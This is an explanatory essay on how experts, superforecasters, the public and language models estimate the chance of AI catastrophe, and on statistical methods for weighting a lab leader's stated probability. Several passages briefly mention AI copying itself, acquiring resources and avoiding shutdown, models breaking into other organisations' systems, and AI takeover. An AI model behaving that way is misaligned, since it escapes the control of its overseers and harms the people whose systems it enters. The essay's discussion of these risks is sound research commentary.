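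The organisers also surveyed the public and found that the answers depended heavily on the format of the question. When asked for a percentage, the typical person put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%. When the organisers asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the typical answer was about 1 in 30 million. Experts are presumably less affected by the format, but interviewers ask lab leaders for a percentage, and few people answer such a question with a number as small as 0.001%.

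By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

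On each of four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results happened largely because AI models improved faster than people expected, so together they favour the experts by closer to 3 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. The smaller ratio is still a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress.

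The tournament's accuracy scores don't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.4% is the better estimate of extinction risk. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Institute found almost no correlation between a person's short-range accuracy and their estimate of any long-range risk. But a weak correlation was likely because the participants' scores were so similar. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the typical individual did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. The result therefore doesn't show whether good forecasters are better at judging extinction risk.

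### Newer figures from an expert panel

The Institute now surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Surveying the same people each time makes it easier to separate real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

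The experts and superforecasters on this panel no longer disagree much about how fast AI will improve. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, and experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from a survey in April and May 2026, found that both groups now give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the nine months before the survey, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts did.

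The panel's experts may still be underestimating AI progress. They predicted the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

The next survey asked about catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts estimated the probability separately for two scenarios. In one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the other, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

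| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert who assumes rapid progress gives a figure at the bottom of the lab leaders' range. Suppose an expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If the expert gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and, for simplicity, treats everything else as slow, the overall probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the labs then persuade the expert that rapid progress is 90% likely, the overall probability rises to 9.2%, even though the expert thinks each scenario is as dangerous as before. The comparison with lab leaders is rough, because the experts' estimates would not count a bloodless AI takeover as a catastrophe but would count an AI-designed plague that killed a billion people.

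The superforecasters on the panel put a 70% chance on a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as a single event in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. Experts put the chance at 62% and the public at 35%.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project and its results. The "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. All the participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or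 its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The concerned group's final median odds were still about 200 times the sceptics', so the median sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%.

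Laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the gap. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically important fields. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the concerned group's chance of catastrophe once it exists was

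20% / 88% = 23%,

and the sceptics' was 0.12% / 90%, or 0.13%. Nearly all of their disagreement was about what happens afterwards.

The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed sharply about how quickly AI would become far more capable than people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes within a thousand years, including the loss of half the population. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

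These forecasts had different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. It is hard to say who is right, because long arguments about the future have a poor record, but nobody can wait to observe human extinction before judging its risk.

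Both groups looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The expected change is small partly because anyone who expected strong evidence against their own view would already have changed it.

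*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern in public debate by a different method, using language models to break down arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk mostly agreed on current facts and on values, but disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it. Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treated extinction as unacceptable but differed on how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. People may have reasons they don't give on a podcast, but similar results from two such different methods are more convincing together than either is alone.

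### How the audience and the definition change the answer

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. They answered the question from the researcher survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

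Before Soares spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The added assumption and two and a half years of AI progress probably both raised the figure, but the main reason is presumably that people who expect AI to be harmless are unlikely to attend a talk arguing that it will kill everyone. After the talk and a discussion of counterarguments, the median rose to the 60–80% range.

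Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. About an hour of discussion shifted the newcomers' estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, while eight weeks had barely moved those of the sceptics in the Institute's project. How well the arguments persuade beginners or superforecasters doesn't show whether they are good. People at the talk may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

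A broader definition of catastrophe can raise the estimate just as far. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers between rounds. They thought that, without extra precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%. The survey defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. The Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less, largely because its definition required about 800 million deaths.

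| Group | Outcome | Horizon | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 project (11) | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | About 0.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
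| Concerned group in the 2023 project (11) | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues (272) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Harvard audience, 2026 (89) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies are largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% before, 60–80% after |

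A lab leader's estimate of 20% looks extreme next to the top rows of this table and moderate next to the bottom ones, so anyone citing "what experts think" can choose a row that suits their argument.

### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied much less than people's do. In 88% of answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

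The models learned from much of the same text, including news reports of Dario Amodei's and Geoffrey Hinton's figures and probably the published results of the researcher survey itself. Their developers then trained them further to answer in ways that people prefer. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the explanations. This result therefore shouldn't be counted as 241 separate expert opinions that support the lab leaders. If Amodei cited the models' 10% to support his own range, his evidence would be partly based on his own estimates.

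Averaging many opinions improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. If n estimates are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between the 241 models is 0.5, together they are about as informative as two independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.9, that falls to 1.1. Both correlations are guesses, because nobody has measured the actual one for this question.

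It is harder to dismiss the rise in the typical model's estimate, from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be the most capable. The higher estimates may reflect a better grasp of what AI can do, or greater recall of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give such answers. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates, which fits the recall explanation slightly better.

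### Information, selection or starting assumptions

Private information probably explains only a small part of the gap between lab leaders and outsiders. The concerned group in the 2023 project gave 25% at the start, which is the top of Amodei's current range. Its recruiters had looked for worried experts, not people who had seen unreleased models. In the University College London survey, researchers in industry were no more likely than academics to name existential risk as their main concern. This is weaker evidence, because most researchers in industry don't work at the leading labs, and naming a main concern is different from estimating its probability.

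Starting assumptions explain much more of the disagreement. The two sides of the 2023 project worked through the arguments together for eight weeks, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 200. The assumptions common in a group depend on who joins it, and people who already feared AI founded several of the leading labs.

Outsiders have better reason to move toward the labs' view on the speed of AI progress than on any other part of the disagreement. Labs have mostly predicted capabilities better than outsiders have, though their dates were often too early. The panel's experts think rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely, but that leaves most of the 200-fold disagreement unexplained.

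Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A lab could ask new employees for their probability of catastrophe before they start, then again every six months. Researchers could ask the same questions of people who turned down a job there. If only the employees' estimates rose, something about working at the lab would be the cause. To tell whether employees were responding to evidence or to their colleagues' attitudes, the researchers could compare staff who see confidential test results with staff in sales or recruitment, who hear the same conversations but don't see the results.

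A more direct test would give a few dozen superforecasters confidential access to unreleased models and internal safety reports, and record their estimates before and after. If their estimates rose from 0.4% to 5% or 10%, outsiders would have good reason to believe that lab leaders know something important. If the estimates barely changed, the labs' higher figures would have to come mostly from the assumptions of the people who work there.

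Starting assumptions are harder to test, but the 2023 participants agreed in advance on some evidence that should matter to both sides. The sceptics said they would become more worried if tests showed AI copying itself and resisting shutdown, and the concerned group would worry less if no such ability had appeared by 2030. The Institute could now ask the same 22 people whether the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face changed their minds.

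## How to turn a stated probability into a weight

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 2%, then hears a lab leader say 20%, and both mean the same outcome over the same period. The forecaster can treat the statement as evidence, average the two numbers, or first test the leader on questions with known answers. Each method needs an input that the forecaster has to guess or measure, and that input can move the new estimate almost anywhere between 2% and 20%.

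### Treating the statement as evidence

A forecaster can treat a lab leader's statement as evidence and apply Bayes' rule to it. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) treats this as the correct method for anyone able to carry it out. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the leader would say "20%" if a catastrophe were coming, divided by the probability that the leader would say it if one were not.

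The forecaster's starting odds are 2 to 98. If the leader would state 20% half the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 and the forecaster's estimate rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the leader would state it only 10% of the time when the danger isn't real, the ratio is 5 and the estimate rises to 9.3%. To adopt the leader's 20%, the forecaster would need a ratio of 12.25, which would require lowering that 10% to about 4%. Anyone who thinks no such number is warranted can use a ratio close to 1.

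Access, sincerity and selection matter because they change these two chances. Good inside information increases the difference between them, because a leader who has it will be alarmed more often when the danger is real and less often when it isn't. Salesmanship reduces the difference. Suppose half of all leaders would say 20% whatever the truth, while the rest, who are well informed and sincere, would have a 50% chance of saying it if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Across all leaders, the chances become 75% and 55%, the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.4, and the forecaster's estimate rises only to 2.7%.

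The result is the same if that half are honest but were already worried when they joined the industry. For this calculation, the forecaster needs to estimate only how often such leaders would give the same answer in a safe world, not whether they are sincere. If leaders understate their fears in public, as Jacob Coxon claims, the chance of hearing 20% falls in both the safe world and the dangerous one. The ratio rises only if that chance falls by a larger factor in the safe world.

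Selection also affects which leaders the forecaster hears. Suppose there are ten, each with the same 50% and 10% chances of saying 20%, and their answers are independent. If the forecaster picks one in advance and that person says 20%, the ratio is 5. If the forecaster learns from the news only that at least one of the ten said it, the chances of that are 99.9% and 65%, so the ratio is about 1.5.

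The historical cases give some guidance on the ratio. The warning that Russia would invade Ukraine supports a high ratio for claims about a finished model or an existing plan. The cases of the Federal Reserve in 2007 and Kennedy's advisers in 1962 support a low ratio for claims about how people and institutions will react.

### Using the leader's own change of mind

Easwaran and colleagues concede that their ideal method makes unrealistic demands, since a listener needs views about what every possible speaker might say in every possible world. A leader's own history offers a shortcut. If the leader had an estimate before seeing any inside evidence, the change since then shows how strong the leader thinks that evidence is:

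ratio = leader's odds now / leader's odds before access.

| Leader's estimate before access | Ratio implied by 20% now | Forecaster moves from 2% to |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.25 | 20% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 8.8% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 4.4% |
| 20% | 1 | 2% |

So the same 20% can justify a forecaster adopting the leader's estimate or keeping their own. The shortcut works only if the leader judged the evidence well and the forecaster hadn't already seen it. By this measure, Dario Amodei's further access between 2023 and 2026 produced a ratio of about 1.2.

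Dividing by the leader's earlier odds is essential. Easwaran and colleagues also propose a simpler rule called upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", which multiplies two people's odds. In our example it gives 0.5%, so the forecaster would become less worried after hearing a figure ten times their own. This is because upco suits people who start from 50%, for whom any lower number is evidence against the event. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that if both people start from some other shared probability, multiplying their odds counts that starting point twice, and dividing by the starting odds once corrects this. With that correction, upco "effectively adds your interlocutor's evidence to your own", which is how *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes the idea behind it.

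### Averaging log-odds

A forecaster who doesn't want to guess conditional chances can take a weighted average instead. The usual recommendation is to average log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds. If w is the weight on the leader,

ln(new odds) = (1 − w) × ln(forecaster's odds) + w × ln(leader's odds).

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that log-odds are a natural scale because they measure the strength of evidence. Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding the ratio's logarithm to the log-odds. If people started from the same probability, the average of their log-odds is therefore what an expert with the same starting point and evidence of average strength would arrive at.

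Every weight in this formula corresponds to a likelihood ratio. The leader's odds are 12.25 times the forecaster's, so

w = ln(ratio) / ln(12.25).

| Weight on the leader | Equivalent likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 6.7% |
| 75% | 6.5 | 11.8% |

The earlier ratios of 1.25 and 5 correspond to weights of 9% and 64%. Splitting the difference with the leader, a weight of 50%, commits the forecaster to thinking that the leader is 3.5 times as likely to say 20% when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not. A forecaster who thinks that ratio is too high should choose a lower weight.

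Averaging the probabilities themselves gives a higher answer, 11% at equal weights. Easwaran and colleagues object that when a listener hears several speakers, the result depends on their order. A sceptic's degree of confidence also barely affects a plain average. A forecaster who began at 0.02% would move to 10%, close to the 11% for one who began at 2%. Averaging log-odds would move the first forecaster only to 0.7%.

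Tammet and colleagues show that plain averaging still gives the correct probability when only one of two accounts applies and the listener doesn't know which. Some people see the AI debate this way and think either the lab leaders or their critics understand the danger. If a forecaster gives each side a 50% chance of being right, and would accept the number of whichever side was right, the correct answer is 11%.

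Neither average can fall outside the two numbers it combines, so averaging is a mistake when people have found separate evidence. Suppose two researchers both began at 0.1%, and each then found different, independent evidence that raised their estimate to 2%. Both averages give 2%, but combining the evidence gives 29%, because each finding multiplies the odds by about 20. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy. It would matter if two rival labs had independently found different signs of danger, but much less if their leaders had read the same essays.

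### Cooke's classical model

The weight in these averages is still a guess. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure it, known as the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe 33 studies that used it, each with between 4 and 21 experts. The steps are:

1. Each expert answers 7 to 17 test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will.
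2. For each quantity, the expert usually gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, an even chance of falling either side of the middle one, and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one.
3. The analyst scores calibration as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000.
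4. The analyst scores how informative the answers are, with higher scores for narrower ranges.
5. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst averages the others' answers to the real questions.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports a test question that asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Their middle values averaged 533, and the correct answer was 200.

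To continue the example, suppose the leader scores 0.3 for calibration and 2 for informativeness, and the forecaster scores 0.6 and 1.5. Multiplying each pair gives 0.6 for the leader and 0.9 for the forecaster, so the leader's weight is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. Cooke's model averages probabilities, so the new estimate is 9.2%. Averaging log-odds instead gives 5.3%. If the leader fell below the calibration cut-off, the forecaster's estimate would stay at 2%.

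Volcanologists have used the model on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where a volcano began erupting in 1995 and killed 19 people in June 1997. A panel of scientists then began regular risk assessments, and later met about every six months to estimate the chance of events such as a large explosion over the following year. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) compared 110 of these probabilities with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% did better than an uninformed forecast.

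That is encouraging, but an uninformed forecast is easy to beat, and Aspinall and Wadge were reporting on a process they had worked on. The panel also had advantages that lab leaders lack. It forecast the same volcano repeatedly, knew how similar volcanoes had behaved, and found out within about a year whether it had been right.

### Whether scoring experts beats treating them equally

Most experts need some such test. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the same 33 studies were statistically accurate. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing. Cooke wrote in *Resources* that good forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons". In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, only two of nine participants were well calibrated on 14 test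 questions. Both were surgical trainees, and they received 93% of the weight between them. This lowered the range of the panel's estimates of patients' 30-day risk of death from 21–63% to 12–51%.

Researchers check whether the weights help on new questions by setting them with some of the test questions and scoring them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 5.6 million tries.

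The advantage came from narrower ranges. Calibration on the held-out questions was slightly worse with performance weights, scoring 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. The advantage also depends on a score that Cooke designed, and he co-wrote both comparisons. Earlier tests by other researchers had mixed results. In one, performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Another pair of researchers found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they expanded the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that those tests, which held out one question at a time, were biased against performance weights.

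A short test also can't separate people of similar skill. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Ten or twenty questions can identify a terrible forecaster but can't justify giving one lab leader 40% of the weight and another 30%.

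Questions about AI would have a further problem, because their answers tend to move together. If models improve faster in a given year than anyone expected, the true values will exceed most people's ranges on every question about capabilities, and even a well-calibrated leader will score badly. In simulations by Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, the usual score wrongly rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also examined three real studies, in which 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

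A good test for lab leaders would therefore mix subjects:

- For capabilities, it could ask how long a software task a rival's next model will complete 80% of the time.
- For misalignment, it could ask in how many of 1,000 trials a new model will break a rule that its developers gave it.
- For society's response, it could ask how many governments will pass a certain kind of law within a year, or what share of companies will install an urgent security fix within a month.

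The analyst should score each topic separately, since the labs' public record has been better on capabilities than on how other people would respond. Even a leader with a perfect score would have been tested on questions very different from extinction. The test would therefore be more useful for identifying leaders who deserve little weight than for justifying heavy weight on those who pass.

### Ten colleagues who agree

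A forecaster who hears ten lab employees say 20% should not count them as ten independent estimates, because their errors are probably related. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number "tend to be remarkably low".

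Suppose that each person's estimate has an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The average of n estimates has a variance of

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

An average of k independent estimates would have a variance of s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voices, the same correction that shrank the 241 language models to one or two opinions:

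k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent people. However many more are added, the total can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, which here is 1.25. If the 1,300 signatories of the July 2026 letter were that similar, they would also count as about 1.25. Two people from different backgrounds whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 1.5, so adding one such person to a single opinion helps more than adding nine colleagues.

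The effect on the example is large. If each statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, ten independent ones multiply the odds by 1.25^10, or 9.3, and raise the forecaster's estimate from 2% to 16%. Ten statements that count as 1.2 multiply the odds by 1.25^1.2, or 1.3, and raise it to 2.6%. (Using k as the exponent is exact when errors follow a normal distribution and approximate otherwise.)

Lohn makes a similar distinction using two experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and are each only 30% reliable. If the experts are independent, their combined evidence for catastrophe is 7.8%, more than either expert's discounted figure (4.5% and 6%). If they merely read the same articles, it is about 5.2%, between those two figures.

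Nobody can measure how correlated people's errors about catastrophe are, but the test questions would help here too. If colleagues tend to err in the same direction on those, they probably do on extinction as well. Even independent forecasts may be worth less than the formula implies. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' single-number forecasts include so many enormous misses that their average may never settle, however many are added. This applies more to forecasts of dates or damage than to probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

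### Counting the same argument twice

A forecaster may have already adjusted for a lab leader's reasons before hearing the leader's number. Suppose the forecaster started at a probability of 0.5%, read the leader's essay on the dangers of AI and moved to 2%. The leader then says 20% in an interview. If anyone who had written that essay would give roughly that figure, the interview adds no new information, and the forecaster should stay at 2%. Applying a ratio of 5 would count the essay's arguments twice.

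The safest remedy is to go back to the estimate from before the essay and choose one ratio for the arguments and the number together. This is hard because few people who follow AI can remember what they thought before they heard from the labs. A starting estimate borrowed from others can also reflect the lab leaders' views already. For example, the researchers who gave a typical estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey had presumably heard the leaders' warnings. The forecaster should also use only one of the methods, since updating on a statement and then averaging with it counts the statement twice.

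### What would make a statement worth more

Lab leaders could make their numbers much more informative at little cost.

- They could define the outcome and the horizon. If the leader's 20% covers a century and the forecaster's 2% covers a decade, the two almost agree, because a constant risk of 20% per century is 2.2% per decade.
- They could give a separate number for each step, such as whether AI becomes capable of a takeover and whether people would then fail to prevent one.
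- They could answer anonymously, through an outside organisation that surveys all senior staff. This would remove most of the commercial and social reasons to shade an answer. Comparing the results with public statements would also test whether executives really are more worried in private.
- They could keep a dated record of their estimates, starting from before they joined, so that listeners could see how much inside evidence had moved them.
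- They could disclose the evidence behind any change. Listeners could then judge its strength themselves instead of inferring it from the leader's reaction.

Separate probabilities for each step help because a forecaster can trust a leader on some steps and not others. Suppose the forecaster's 2% combines a 20% chance that AI becomes capable of a takeover with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, while the leader's 20% combines 80% and 25%. If the forecaster gives the leader's log-odds a weight of 75% on the first step and 25% on the second, the results are 67% and 13%, which multiply to 8.5%. A forecaster who knew only the overall figures and cautiously gave the leader a weight of 25% would get 3.7%.

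Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, and other organisations have tried this approach on a smaller danger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. For one model, nine security experts estimated how AI would change these quantities, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact results yet, but published them so that other experts can identify which numbers they dispute.

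In December 2025, AI companies' safety frameworks typically set capability thresholds, according to Murray and colleagues, and if a model crossed one in testing, the company added safeguards. Such a framework doesn't measure risk, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduce it, and it gives a leader no calculation on which to base a p(doom).

The labs have made the most progress on disclosure. Anthropic has published internal data on how much AI speeds up its research and has described its models' break-ins to other organisations' systems, but it has not linked either to a probability of catastrophe. Among the well-known personal estimates, Evan Hubinger's is the closest to a usable forecast because it specifies the outcome and the decade. However, it is only a lower bound and has no separate number for each step.
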